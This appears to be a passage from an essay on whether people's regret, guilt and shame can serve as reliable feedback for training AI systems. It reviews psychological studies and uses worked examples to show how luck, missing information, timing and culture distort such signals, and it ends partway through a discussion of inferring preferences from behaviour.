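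None of these studies shows that a language model can predict a person's regret better than the person can. A model might have an advantage over an angry sender because it could compare the draft with many earlier messages and what their senders said about them later. Researchers could test this by asking the sender and the model to predict the sender's regret before the message goes out, hiding the model's prediction from the sender, and asking the sender the next day how much they regret sending it. But senders who foresaw regret would often delete the draft, so the results would mostly cover messages that their senders were not worried about.

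## How luck, missing information and time distort the regret people feel

Someone who reports how much they regret a message to a friend the day after sending it no longer has to predict anything, but their answer can still mislead a learning system about whether sending it was a mistake. They may have been unlucky, or may never learn how the friend would have taken a milder draft. To meet premise 4, the system must account for how luck and missing information change the regret people feel.

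### Decisions judged by their results

People tend to think better of a decision that turns out well, even when luck determined the result, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it with short descriptions of other people's decisions. In one, a man of 55 with a painful heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the physician had known the same things in both cases.

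The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and those seven had shown the bias too.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The bias was again present, though smaller, among people who said that outcomes should not count, but few people said so this time. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, participants averaged more than 4 on a five-point scale. Many people see nothing wrong with including luck, so developers can't expect people to leave it out of their reports.

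Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is why governments investigate crashes and not safe landings. People judging their own decisions need this evidence less because they were there, but they may misremember how things looked at the time. In experiments from 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending if they hadn't known. Their answers were higher than those of people who didn't know, an effect called hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey excluded it by stating the probabilities, but in everyday life it can add to outcome bias. A sender who learns that the friend was hurt may think worse of the decision and also believe that the hurt was obvious all along.

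People in these experiments rated strangers' decisions instead of feelings. In *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg (2025) asked people about regret over their own choices. Their 176 participants played a game in which they repeatedly picked fruit from one of three trees. The trees gave ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time, which players had to discover for themselves. Some players rated their regret whenever they picked a rotten fruit. On a 100-point scale, their regret was about 14 points lower when the rotten fruit came from the best tree than when it came from the worst. Every rating followed the same bad result, so luck can't explain the difference, and regret does carry some information about the quality of a choice. But the researchers didn't ask about regret after ripe fruit, so the study can't show whether players regretted picking a bad tree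 when it gave them a ripe one.

### When people never see the alternative

Suppose a bet pays 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2, while a safe option always pays 2. The bet is worth 6 on average, 4 more than the safe option. Suppose also that people's regret equals how much more they would have gotten from the other option.

| Choice | Regret if the bet wins | Regret if the bet loses | Expected regret |
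|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Safe option, and the person learns how the bet went | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Safe option, and the person never learns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone learns both results, the safe option brings 4 more units of regret than the bet, which is exactly the gap in expected value. This is no coincidence. Expected regret is the average of the better payoff minus the average of the payoff received:

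$$\text{bet: } 8.4 - 6 = 2.4 \qquad\qquad \text{safe option: } 8.4 - 2 = 6.4$$

The better payoff is 10 when the bet wins and 2 when it loses, for an average of 8.4. This average is the same whichever option a person chooses, so a learner that minimises average regret will choose the same option as one that maximises average payoff. The match is exact only if regret grows in proportion to the shortfall, but it shows that luck needn't ruin the signal. Individual reports are misleading, since one in five people who choose the safe option see the bet lose and regret nothing, but the errors cancel over many people.

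Missing information is a harder problem. If people who choose the safe option never learn how the bet would have gone, they report no regret, while the bettors still report an average of 2.4. The learner therefore recommends the safe option, which leaves each person 4 worse off on average, and collecting more reports only makes it more confident in the mistake. A system could cause this by concealing alternatives, but it can also happen when no one hides anything.

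A learner can recover the right order if enough of the safe choosers learn the result. If a share *f* of them do, their average regret is 6.4*f*, which exceeds 2.4 once *f* is above three eighths. A better solution is to record what each person knew and treat the unseen comparisons as missing data instead of zeros. The learner could then fill the gaps from the bettors' results: bettors won 80% of the time, so about 80% of the safe choosers must have missed out on 8. This works for a roulette wheel, where the bet would have gone the same way for anyone, but less well for surgery, because patients who choose an operation may be healthier than those who decline it.

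People can feel regret about an alternative even if they never saw its outcome. In four experiments with 1,746 adults in total, *The One That Got Away* found that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see the forgone outcome than when they did. They imagined it as better than it was. The explanation is partly statistical. When someone compares many uncertain options, they have often overestimated the ones that look best, including the runner-up. They then learn the true value of the option they chose, but don't get the information they need to correct their estimate of the runner-up.

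In the example, the learner would still rank the options correctly if safe choosers imagined the bet's average result of 6, because they would then feel regret of 4. But suppose the bet had only an even chance of winning, so that it was worth 0 and the safe option was better. With full information, expected regret would be 6 for the bet and 4 for the safe option. If safe choosers never saw the result and were sure they would have won, they would feel regret of 8, and the learner would wrongly recommend the bet. To avoid this error, it would have to ask people what they think would have happened, as well as how much they regret their choice.

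Showing people the result of the option not chosen also lets luck affect their judgments. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won.

### Near misses, shortlists and rationalisation

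People feel worse about a bad result when they can easily imagine a better one. Behavioral Scientist's *What Can We Learn from the Solace of 'At Least'* describes research on television interviews with medal-winning athletes. Bronze medallists tended to say that at least they had won a medal, while silver medallists dwelt on how they might have won gold. A system that treated more frequent "if only" remarks as a sign of a worse result would rank third place above second.

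This effect would be hard to subtract because it is inconsistent. Near misses increased regret in Fernandez-Duque and Landers's contest but not among the subway riders.

Merely considering some options before choosing can also make people regret a loss more. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had 48 people play a mining game in which they chose one of 36 blocks, hoping to find an emerald. On some turns they first had to pick out a few blocks to consider. This gave them no information about where the emerald was, but they regretted losing about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than on turns without a shortlist. The more blocks they had shortlisted, the less they regretted losing, perhaps because their attention was spread across more of them.

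A chatbot that offered two drafts might therefore cause more regret than one that offered a single draft, even if the messages people sent were equally good. Developers who compared the two versions by regret might conclude that offering alternatives had made the advice worse.

Rationalisation can hide regret altogether. The Harvard students who could not exchange a photograph came to like it more than students who could exchange theirs. Customers of a shop that refuses refunds might report less regret than customers of a competitor that gives them, even though both shops sell the same goods. A learner should be wary of low regret after choices that people can't reverse, since those are the choices they have the most reason to rationalise.

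### Regret over action and inaction

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two investors. Paul considered switching his shares to another company but kept them, while George switched his. Each found that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite, and most people thought George would feel worse. Researchers call this the action effect, and many later studies have reproduced it.

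Both men lost the same amount, so the extra regret is not evidence that George cared more about money. A learner that tried to minimise regret would lean towards leaving things as they are. For example, it might give too much weight to a vaccine's side effects, which follow from acting, and too little to the disease, which follows from doing nothing. Researchers disagree about whether people judge vaccines this way.

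The action effect also depends on what other people consider normal. In Feldman and Albarracín's *Norm theory and the action-effect*, 76 people read about two traders like Paul and George who worked for the same firm. The share who expected the trader who switched to feel more regret was 88% when the firm valued caution, 72% with no information about its preferences, and 56% when it valued bold action. In two of their three later experiments, a norm in favour of action reversed the effect. A system that learned from traders' regret could therefore recommend more trading at one firm than at another with identical investments.

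How much regret people expect someone to feel also depends on what is normal for that person. Feldman and Albarracín recount a scenario by Kahneman and Dale Miller in which two drivers are robbed by hitchhikers. One almost never gives lifts and the other often does. Of 138 people, 88% thought the first driver would feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise the second more severely.

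In all these scenarios, readers predicted the feelings of imaginary people, whereas players in the mining game and a related roulette game rated their own regret after a loss. The players regretted not choosing the winning option more than choosing the losing one. This is weak evidence against the action effect, because every player had made an active choice and was describing the same decision in two ways. But it suggests that people could give different answers about the same message when asked "How much do you regret sending this?" and "How much do you regret not sending something milder?"

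### How regrets change over the years

In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) argued that actions cause more pain at first, but that people regret inactions more in the long run. In one of their studies, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats about their biggest regrets. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted an action more than an inaction, but only 16% did when looking back on their whole lives.

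A much larger test found a smaller shift. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, analysed cards that 2,600 visitors filled in at a Chicago science museum. Of those asked about the last few days, 58% were more troubled by an action, compared with 51% of those asked about their life so far. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that inactions did not dominate because many of the visitors were young and had less past to look back on. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2022 attempt by Yeung and Feldman supported the pattern in three of four studies, with weaker effects, and failed to find it in the fourth. Age can't easily explain the results of *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets*, in which people's greatest regrets were 22 years old on average and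 only 54% of them were about inaction.

Richardson and Gilovich describe several reasons for the shift. People can often do something about a regretted action, such as apologising, and they work harder to come to terms with the ones they can't repair. When they regret not acting, they tend to exaggerate how well acting would have gone, and the worries that held them back seem less serious as the years pass. A woman who didn't start a business at 30 because she had small children and no savings may at 60 remember the idea better than her reasons for not pursuing it. Her regret is partly a result of forgetting, and a learner that treated it as accurate would underestimate how good those reasons were.

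Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. He tested this with his opponents, Gilovich and Medvec, in three studies reported in *Varieties of Regret*. Regrets about actions mainly brought "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets about inactions brought wistfulness, as Kahneman expected, but also some despair, so neither side was entirely right. For a learner, wistful regret is useful evidence of what someone admires or once hoped for, but poor evidence that their life would have gone better if they had acted, or that they want help to change it now.

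Gilovich later connected long-term regrets with the ideal self, the person someone hoped to become. "The failure to be your ideal self is usually an inaction," he says in Blog Herald's *Studies on regret suggest people are surprisingly good at making peace*. Failures to do what one ought tend to be more concrete and easier to put right. This fits the finding by Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues that people felt more regret about falling short of their ideals than of their obligations. If Gilovich's account is right, a system that asked people about the past 20 years would collect more regrets about languages never learned, and fewer about how they had treated each other, than one that asked about last week, and neither set of answers would fully show what they value.

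### What patients regret

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence on regret about real decisions. Most researchers measure it with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues developed in 2003. Patients rate how far they agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* explains that each answer gets 1 to 5 points, with 5 the most regretful, and that researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. They usually call a score above 25 high regret.

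A patient can cross that threshold without expressing regret. If they agree, but not strongly, that the decision was right and wise, and disagree that they regret it, they get 2 points for each answer and score 25. Changing one of those answers to neutral raises the score to 30, which counts as high regret. Only someone who chooses the most favourable answer every time scores 0. The scale also combines the harm a treatment did with the wisdom of choosing it, so it can't separate a bad decision from bad luck.

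In a survey of 1,373 Canadians with chronic pain, *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports that 84% had some regret about their most difficult decision and 50% had an important level of it. But the median regret score was 25, which is what a patient gets by endorsing the decision, but not strongly.

We learn more from comparing groups, and the differences are large. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* found high regret in 12% of its prostate cancer patients, while *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* found it in 39%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the prevalence and determinants of decision regret* combined 25 studies of older people with chronic diseases and estimated that 24.8% regretted a treatment decision. Results varied so much between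 the studies that the average is a poor guide to regret about any particular treatment.

Some predictors of regret have little to do with how well people chose. In the same review, patients who became incontinent after treatment had twice the odds of regret. If 20% of the other patients regretted their treatment, about 33% of the incontinent ones would. Many of them may have accepted a reasonable risk and been unlucky. But they may also have learned that living with incontinence is worse than they imagined when they agreed to the treatment. A system advising future patients should tell them this. It shouldn't conclude from the regret alone that the treatment was a mistake, particularly since the patients who regret it can't know how they would have fared without it.

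Regret also varies with people's circumstances. Among patients having chemotherapy for colorectal cancer, *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret* found more regret in those with lower incomes and less social support. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that regret correlated modestly with depression and poor quality of life, though Men and colleagues found no significant link with depression in older patients. If a system compared two hospitals by their patients' regret, it might wrongly give a lower rating to the one that treated poorer people. But correcting for income could discount justified regret, because poorer patients may have had fewer treatments to choose from.

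The decision process does seem to matter for regret. Patients who felt torn or uncertain during a consultation later reported more regret, according to *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, and Men and colleagues found slightly more regret among those who received too little information. But both findings are correlations, and people prone to doubt might score highly on all of these measures.

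Experiments on decision aids, which explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them, are a better test of whether regret follows the quality of a decision. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covered 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Medicine Today's *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* reports that patients who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and made choices that better matched their values. Its only finding on regret is that the aids did not increase it. If regret closely followed decision quality, these patients should have felt clearly less regret. A developer who relied on regret scores alone could have abandoned a tool that helped people choose what they wanted.

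The patients with the most to regret may also be missing from the data. *Regret concerning treatment decisions in patients with primary or secondary brain tumors* acknowledges that people who died soon after treatment were underrepresented, and that those who did not return the questionnaire probably had more regret than those who did. Reports from chatbot users likewise leave out people with the most to regret.

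### When should a system ask?

Asking people about regret too early can make their choices worse. In the fruit-picking game, Petrova and her co-authors randomly assigned players to answer questions about regret during the first 30 turns, during the last 30, or not at all. Players who answered early then chose slightly worse trees than those who never answered, and collected about 1.6 fewer pieces of ripe fruit out of a possible 42. Late questions made no clear difference. The players' choices fitted a model in which people who pick a rotten fruit imagine that the other trees would have given them a ripe one. Imagining this can easily lead someone who is still learning which tree is best to give up on a good one. A chatbot that asked a new investor about regret after every bad week might likewise lead them to abandon a good investment.

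Asking late gives people time to repair, rationalise or romanticise what happened. The medical studies can't show how quickly this happens, because they mostly compare different patients instead of following the same ones. Men and colleagues found marginally more regret among patients treated longer ago, while the prostate study found no relationship between regret and time. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions before cancer treatment, notes that regret may change over time and that some researchers recommend distinguishing immediate from delayed regret.

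The best time to ask about regret therefore depends on the decision. A system should wait until the person has seen the consequence they were choosing for, which might take a day for a message and a year for an operation. It could then ask again much later and record both answers, along with what the person had learned about the alternative by each date. If the sender regrets the harsh message on Tuesday but not a month later, after an apology and a good dinner with the friend, the second answer doesn't cancel the first, because the sender may still not want to write to a friend like that again, even though the friendship survived.

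## What research on guilt and shame says about moral feedback

Only the sender rates the chatbot, so a system trained on ratings can entirely miss the harm the harsh message did to the friend who received it. If the sender later feels guilt or remorse, those feelings can give the system some information about that harm, but regret about the sender's own losses can't.

What the system learns depends on how people respond to feeling bad about harm they caused. It can learn a lot from someone who admits the harm and apologises, but someone who hides, or decides that the person they hurt deserved it, gives it no information or a misleading account. Many psychologists believe that guilt tends to produce the first response and shame the second.

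### The case for guilt over shame

The psychologist June Tangney developed much of this argument. People who feel guilty about an act can often do something about it, such as confess, apologise or pay for the damage. Shame is about the kind of person one is, which is much harder to change, so people who feel ashamed want to hide or escape, and they may get angry and blame someone else.

Much of the evidence comes from the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, or TOSCA, which Tangney and two colleagues developed in 1989. *Preliminary validation in Spanish of the Test of Self Conscious Affect* (2005) describes a version with 15 scenarios. In a typical scenario, a person realises in the late afternoon that they forgot to meet a friend for lunch. Participants rate how likely they would be to respond in each of several ways, on a five-point scale. Thinking "I'm inconsiderate" counts towards their shame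 score, and thinking that they should make it up to the friend counts towards their guilt score. Other responses are blaming someone else or dismissing the mistake. The scores measure how prone a person is to guilt or shame in general, not what they feel on a particular day.

Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez examined whether these tendencies predict crime in *Two Faces of Shame* (2014). Shortly after 476 inmates arrived in jail, the researchers measured how prone each was to guilt, shame and blaming others. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. The interviews covered both arrests and crimes that the police had not detected, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that first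 year. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall, but it had two opposite effects in the researchers' model.

Suppose each extra point of shame makes an inmate blame others half a point more, and each point of blame adds 8 percentage points to the chance of reoffending. Each point of shame then adds 4 percentage points through blame. If it also lowers the chance by 4 percentage points in some other way, the two effects cancel out, and inmates with more shame will reoffend at the same rate as those with less.

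The wish to hide accounted for most of this pattern. The researchers, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*, suggest that people who withdraw after release may avoid criminal friends, or use the time alone to think about what another arrest would feel like. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. They also couldn't assign people to feel guilt or shame, so guilt-prone inmates may have reoffended less for other reasons, such as having a family to go home to.

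Other studies support the claim about guilt more consistently than the claim about shame. *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a correlation of −0.28 between guilt and delinquency. The link was stronger for self-reported offences than for official records. One possible reason is that people who want to make a good impression claim more guilt and admit to fewer crimes. The meta-analysis also linked shame to less delinquency, but more weakly. In a study of 97 adolescent offenders, however, Spice found that those with more shame reoffended more.

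If shame does lead people to blame others, a chatbot can easily misread that shame. A sender who writes "She's always been oversensitive" may feel nothing about the message or may feel too ashamed to admit that it was cruel. In both cases, a system that took the sentence literally would learn that the message was fine.

### Does the TOSCA measure guilt?

The guilt score in the lunch scenario comes from wanting to make it up to the friend. Someone could want to do that without feeling bad, so the scale may measure a readiness to make amends instead of a feeling. *What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure* (Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa, 2011) tested this by convincing students that they had done something wrong.

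In the first experiment, most of the 77 students rated an applicant for a teaching job whose CV implied that she was Black, Muslim or lesbian. An experimenter then gave them a fake score showing "subtle, almost overt prejudice" towards her group. In another room, in what the students thought was a separate study, they divided £200,000 among eight organisations, three of which served these groups. They also answered questions that measured prejudice.

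Among students who believed they had been prejudiced against a Black or Muslim applicant, those with higher TOSCA guilt scores expressed less prejudice afterwards and gave more money to the groups concerned. But their guilt scores did not predict how guilty they felt, or any other emotion. Shame scores predicted self-critical feelings but not amends. In a second experiment, with 78 students, guilt scores again predicted amends but not feelings, while the link between shame scores and self-criticism could have been due to chance. Only about 40 students in each experiment were in the relevant group, so the researchers could have missed a modest link between guilt scores and feelings.

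The philosopher Alba Montes Sánchez (2014), in *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, argues that the TOSCA assumes what Tangney set out to prove. If the guilt items describe constructive responses and the shame items describe low self-esteem, people with high guilt scores will seem better adjusted. She adds that a finding about people who are often ashamed doesn't show what a single episode of shame does to anyone else. Someone who feels ashamed twice a year might respond quite differently from someone who feels ashamed every day.

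The criticism weakens the claim that feeling guilty makes people behave better. If the measure used with the inmates has the same problem, the 2014 study shows that people inclined to make amends reoffend less, which is a useful but less surprising finding. A later questionnaire, the Guilt and Shame Proneness scale, partly addresses the problem by scoring feelings and responses separately. A chatbot could also separate the two by asking senders both how they feel about the message ("I feel awful") and what they want to do about it ("I'm going to ring her tonight").

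### When shame leads to repair

Shame can also lead people to make amends. Ilona de Hooge (2008) devoted much of her dissertation to this possibility, including a chapter on how ashamed people try to restore their image and protect it from further damage. Montes Sánchez describes experiments by de Hooge and her colleagues in which ashamed people treated others better, but only if the other person had seen what they did. Behaving well could improve that person's opinion of them.

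The link between shame and constructive responses seems to depend heavily on whether people can repair the damage. *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* combined 90 samples with 12,364 people. Shame was linked to responses that were 0.47 standard deviations more constructive when the failure was easier to repair, and 0.34 less constructive when it was harder to repair. If responses follow a bell curve, the average ashamed person would be more constructive than about 68% of other people when repair was easier, but only 37% when it was harder. In a smaller analysis of 42 samples, shame and guilt had almost identical links to constructive responses when repair was easier (0.44 and 0.43). When repair was harder, guilt still had a positive link (0.27), while shame's was close to zero (−0.08).

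When someone writes about having hurt a friend, a system can't assume that "I feel guilty" will lead to an apology and "I'm so ashamed" will not. It would do better to find out whether the person thinks the friendship can recover. It also can't treat an apology as proof of concern for the friend, because an ashamed person may apologise mainly so that others will think well of them.

### Shame as a forecast of what others will think

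The evolutionary psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues think shame depends so much on the audience because it evolved to help people avoid losing the esteem of those they depend on. To avoid that loss, people need to know before acting how much worse others would think of them. According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, this theory implies that anticipated shame should match the size of the loss, weighted by the chance that others will find out.

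The first part has good support. Sznycer and colleagues asked some people how ashamed they would be of various acts, and asked others how badly they would think of someone who did them. The two sets of answers rose and fell together. But the acts differed so much in how disgraceful they were that even a crude sense of shame might have produced this result. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* therefore compared acts within three narrower groups: appropriate, mildly disgraceful and disgraceful. Shame still closely matched the local audience's judgments within each group, in both the United States and India. It also tended to match the judgments of the audience in the other country, though this might not be true in small traditional societies, since the scenarios involved things like libraries and the metro.

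If shame is weighted by the chance of discovery, it would seriously mislead a system that learned from it. Suppose other people's opinion of someone would fall by 8 points if they learned of a cruel private message, and there is a 10% chance that they will. The theory predicts shame of 0.8. A clumsy joke at a party might lower their opinion by only 2 points, but everyone heard it, so the predicted shame is 2. The system would rate the joke as more than twice as bad as the cruel message.

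Shame could also teach a system to enforce local prejudice. Where neighbours despise anyone who leaves their religion or marries outside their caste, people considering either may expect intense shame, and they may be right about how the neighbours would react. A chatbot that tried to spare them this feeling would advise them to conform.

This conclusion would be too strong if, as Miceli and Castelfranchi argue, people feel shame only when they share the standard by which others condemn them. Shame would then also be evidence about their own values. The studies in the United States and India can't show whether this is true, because most people share many of their neighbours' standards. A better test would examine whether people who reject a local standard feel ashamed of breaking it or only fear the consequences. Until there is better evidence, a system could use shame to predict how others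 will react, which the sender of a message may well want to know, without taking it to show whether the act was wrong.

### Guilt and what other people expect

Economists have their own account of how guilt affects behaviour, called guilt aversion. In a simple version, a person's satisfaction is

$$U = m - \theta \max(0,\; E - x)$$

where *m* is the money they keep, *E* is what they believe the other person expects to receive, *x* is what that person actually gets, and θ is how much guilt they feel for each euro of disappointment.

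Suppose Ben can either keep €14 and leave Ann nothing or keep €10 and give Ann €10, and his θ is 1. If he thinks Ann expects €8, taking the €14 is worth 14 − 8 = 6 to him, so he prefers to share and get 10. If he thinks she expects only €2, taking the €14 is worth 14 − 2 = 12, so he takes it. A promise to share could change his choice by raising what he thinks she expects.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let players in an experiment send each other messages, and recorded their promises, lies and beliefs. The results were consistent with the idea that people try to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind version of the experiment, which suggests that worry about what the experimenters would think does not explain the players' behavior.

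A more serious objection is that generosity may shape people's beliefs about what others expect, instead of the other way round. Generous people may assume that others are like them and so believe their partners expect generosity, an error called false consensus. To rule this out, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues told donors what their partners expected (*Testing guilt aversion*, 2010). In three experiments, the correlation between these expectations and donors' generosity was close to zero.

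That result may depend on the method, which was to tell people their partner's real expectation. In *A note on testing guilt aversion*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens compared this method with two others: asking people what they thought their partner expected, and having them choose in advance what to do for each possible expectation. Those two gave similar results, but telling people the real expectation made them kinder when the partner expected little, which would tend to hide guilt aversion. False consensus can't explain choices that people make separately for each possible expectation, so guilt aversion probably exists, but it doesn't fully explain why people keep promises. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate the promise from the expectations it creates, and concluded that people also care about keeping their word for its own sake.

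If guilt does follow expectations, it is a poor measure of harm. Ann loses the same €10 whether she expected €8 or €2, but Ben would feel four times as guilty if she expected €8. People would feel least guilty about mistreating those who have learned to expect it, so a system that measured harm by guilt would protect those victims least.

### Making amends at someone else's expense

Even when guilt leads to repair, the repair may disadvantage someone else. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments that induced guilt in different ways. Guilty people were more generous to the person they had wronged, but this generosity disadvantaged other people rather than themselves.

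In an invented example of this pattern, Maria has spoiled Tom's work and has €30 to divide among herself, Tom, and Lena, who was not involved.

| | Maria | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Maria feels no guilt | €12 | €9 | €9 |
| If Maria feels guilty about Tom | €12 | €14 | €4 |

Tom gets €5 more, all of it from Lena's share. Maria still gives away €18 and keeps the same amount, so her guilt has changed who benefits from her generosity without making her more generous. A system that recorded only what Maria and Tom received would count this as a clear improvement. A system that also recorded Lena's share could still wrongly infer that Maria cares more than three times as much about Tom as about Lena, when the difference may disappear as soon as she feels she has made it up to him.

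The sender of the harsh message might likewise cancel a promised visit to their sister so they can take the friend to dinner. Both the sender and the friend might be pleased with a chatbot that suggested this. The chatbot would have to check who else the plan affects to notice that the sister loses out.

Guilt can also fade when someone else repairs the damage. In five experiments in *The exemplary social emotion guilt* (de Hooge, 2012), people then felt less guilty, had less intention of making amends and behaved less generously. If the friend's brother spends the evening consoling them, the sender may feel less guilty, though the message was just as cruel. A system that learned from guilt would then underestimate how wrong it is to be cruel to people who have others to look after them.

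### Guilt without wrongdoing, and wrongdoing without guilt

The students who received fake prejudice scores felt guilty about something they had not done. On average, those who believed they had been prejudiced against a Black or Muslim applicant gave 21% of the hypothetical £200,000 to the groups concerned, compared with 18% among the other students, so the fake scores increased the amount given by about £6,000. A controlling partner who says "Look what you made me do" can also make someone feel guilty about something they did not do, and a system that trusted this guilt would help the victim apologise for it.

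Guilt can be misplaced even when no one has manipulated the person who feels it. Survivors of a disaster may feel guilty that they lived when others died. People with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, are tormented by moral or religious failings that other people would consider trivial or imaginary. *The Moralizing Effect* lists depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among the conditions that can involve excessive guilt and shame. A survivor's guilt may show how much they cared about the dead, but a system shouldn't infer from it that they did anything wrong.

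An absence of guilt also doesn't show that nothing bad happened. Some people with psychopathic traits harm others and feel little about it. Miceli and Castelfranchi point out that ordinary people protect themselves from guilt by denying that they meant any harm, playing down the damage or deciding that the victim deserved it. They add that people who accept responsibility may punish themselves instead of helping the victim.

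People can also feel guilty about wronging some victims but not others. In the first prejudice experiment, students told they had shown bias against the lesbian applicant felt no more self-critical than students who received no score. A system that learned from their feelings would treat prejudice against lesbians as acceptable and prejudice against Black and Muslim people as wrong.

Guilt and shame also vary with culture, as the strength of regret does. The 2016 meta-analysis suggests that the relation between shame and delinquency may depend on culture. A system that compared the raw strength of people's feelings could therefore conclude that an act was worse in one country than in another when only the way people feel or describe guilt differed.

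### Hearing about people who never rate the system

Despite these problems, remorse can supply information that approval leaves out. Even if a thousand people rate messages that a chatbot drafted for them, developers don't hear from the recipients. Just a few reports from senders, such as "She cried, and I can't stop thinking about it," would show developers that some popular drafts hurt people.

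These reports would still cover some victims much better than others. Suppose people send 100 harsh messages to friends and 100 to customer service staff, and 60 in each group cause real distress. The senders might learn about 40 of the distressed friends but only 2 of the distressed staff. If half of those who find out feel remorse and say so, the system receives 20 reports about friends and 1 about staff. It would then rate harshness towards friends as 20 times as harmful, even though the messages distressed as many staff as friends.

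Developers should treat a report of remorse as a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't take the lack of one as evidence that nobody was hurt. They could ask willing recipients how a message affected them, or pay people to read drafts from the recipient's point of view. For some harms, they will need rules that don't depend on anyone's remorse. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help someone defraud a stranger even if previous fraudsters didn't regret what they did.

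### Is it acceptable to make people feel guilty to collect data?

A system designed to collect more moral feedback could ask for it more often or describe the victim's suffering in more detail. Adding detail would probably produce more guilt, but some of that guilt could be unwarranted. Liang and colleagues show people simulated consequences to improve feedback, which is fairly harmless when paid raters are judging a fictional purchase. But showing a real sender an invented scene of their friend in tears would be much more like giving people the fake prejudice scores.

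The researchers who used those scores told the students about the deception at the end of the session. A company that spread false guilt among millions of users would struggle to do the same, and some of those users would already be depressed or scrupulous. The data would also be poor, because users would feel guilty about something that never happened. Deliberately inducing guilt or shame is therefore hard to justify, even for a developer who cares only about accuracy.

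Asking about guilt that someone already feels is easier to defend. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* studied meetings between offenders and the people they harmed, and found evidence that taking part increased offenders' compunction and their empathy for the victim. Here guilt is part of a process that can also give the victim an apology or compensation. A chatbot that asks about guilt and then helps the user make amends is more plausibly acting in the interests of both the user and the person they harmed than one that only records the answer.

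The same study separates the judgment "What I did was wrong" from the offender's worry that other people are rejecting them. A chatbot could use this distinction, because the judgment is better evidence of what the user values, and the worry is better evidence of what their audience punishes. It should ask about the message rather than the sender's character. For example, it could ask "Would you write it differently now?", which invites a correction. Asking "Are you ashamed of yourself?" may lead the user to hide or to blame the friend.

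Consent matters too, because people who express remorse often confess to something. The inmates in Tangney's research agreed to let researchers see their health and criminal records, film them and interview them at length, according to George Mason University's *Can the Circle Be Broken?* People in jail may not feel entirely free to refuse, but these inmates knew they were taking part in research. Someone who tells a chatbot what they did to their sister may want advice and not know that the conversation could become training data. Developers should ask separately for permission to use such conversations, let people withdraw it later, and give the same help to those who say no.

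## Inferring values from expressions of regret

Someone who sends a friend a harsh message may want to hurt the friend and know how to, or may want to keep the friendship but be bad at it. The message could be the same in either case, so a system learning the person's values has to work out which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be determined from behaviour alone. Armstrong has also suggested that regret could help.

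### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having two parts. The reward function *R* scores what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and blunders. A system sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. At least three absurd explanations therefore fit everything the sender has ever done:

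- They want nothing, and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- They want to do exactly what they do, and always succeed.
- They want to do the opposite of what they do, and always fail.

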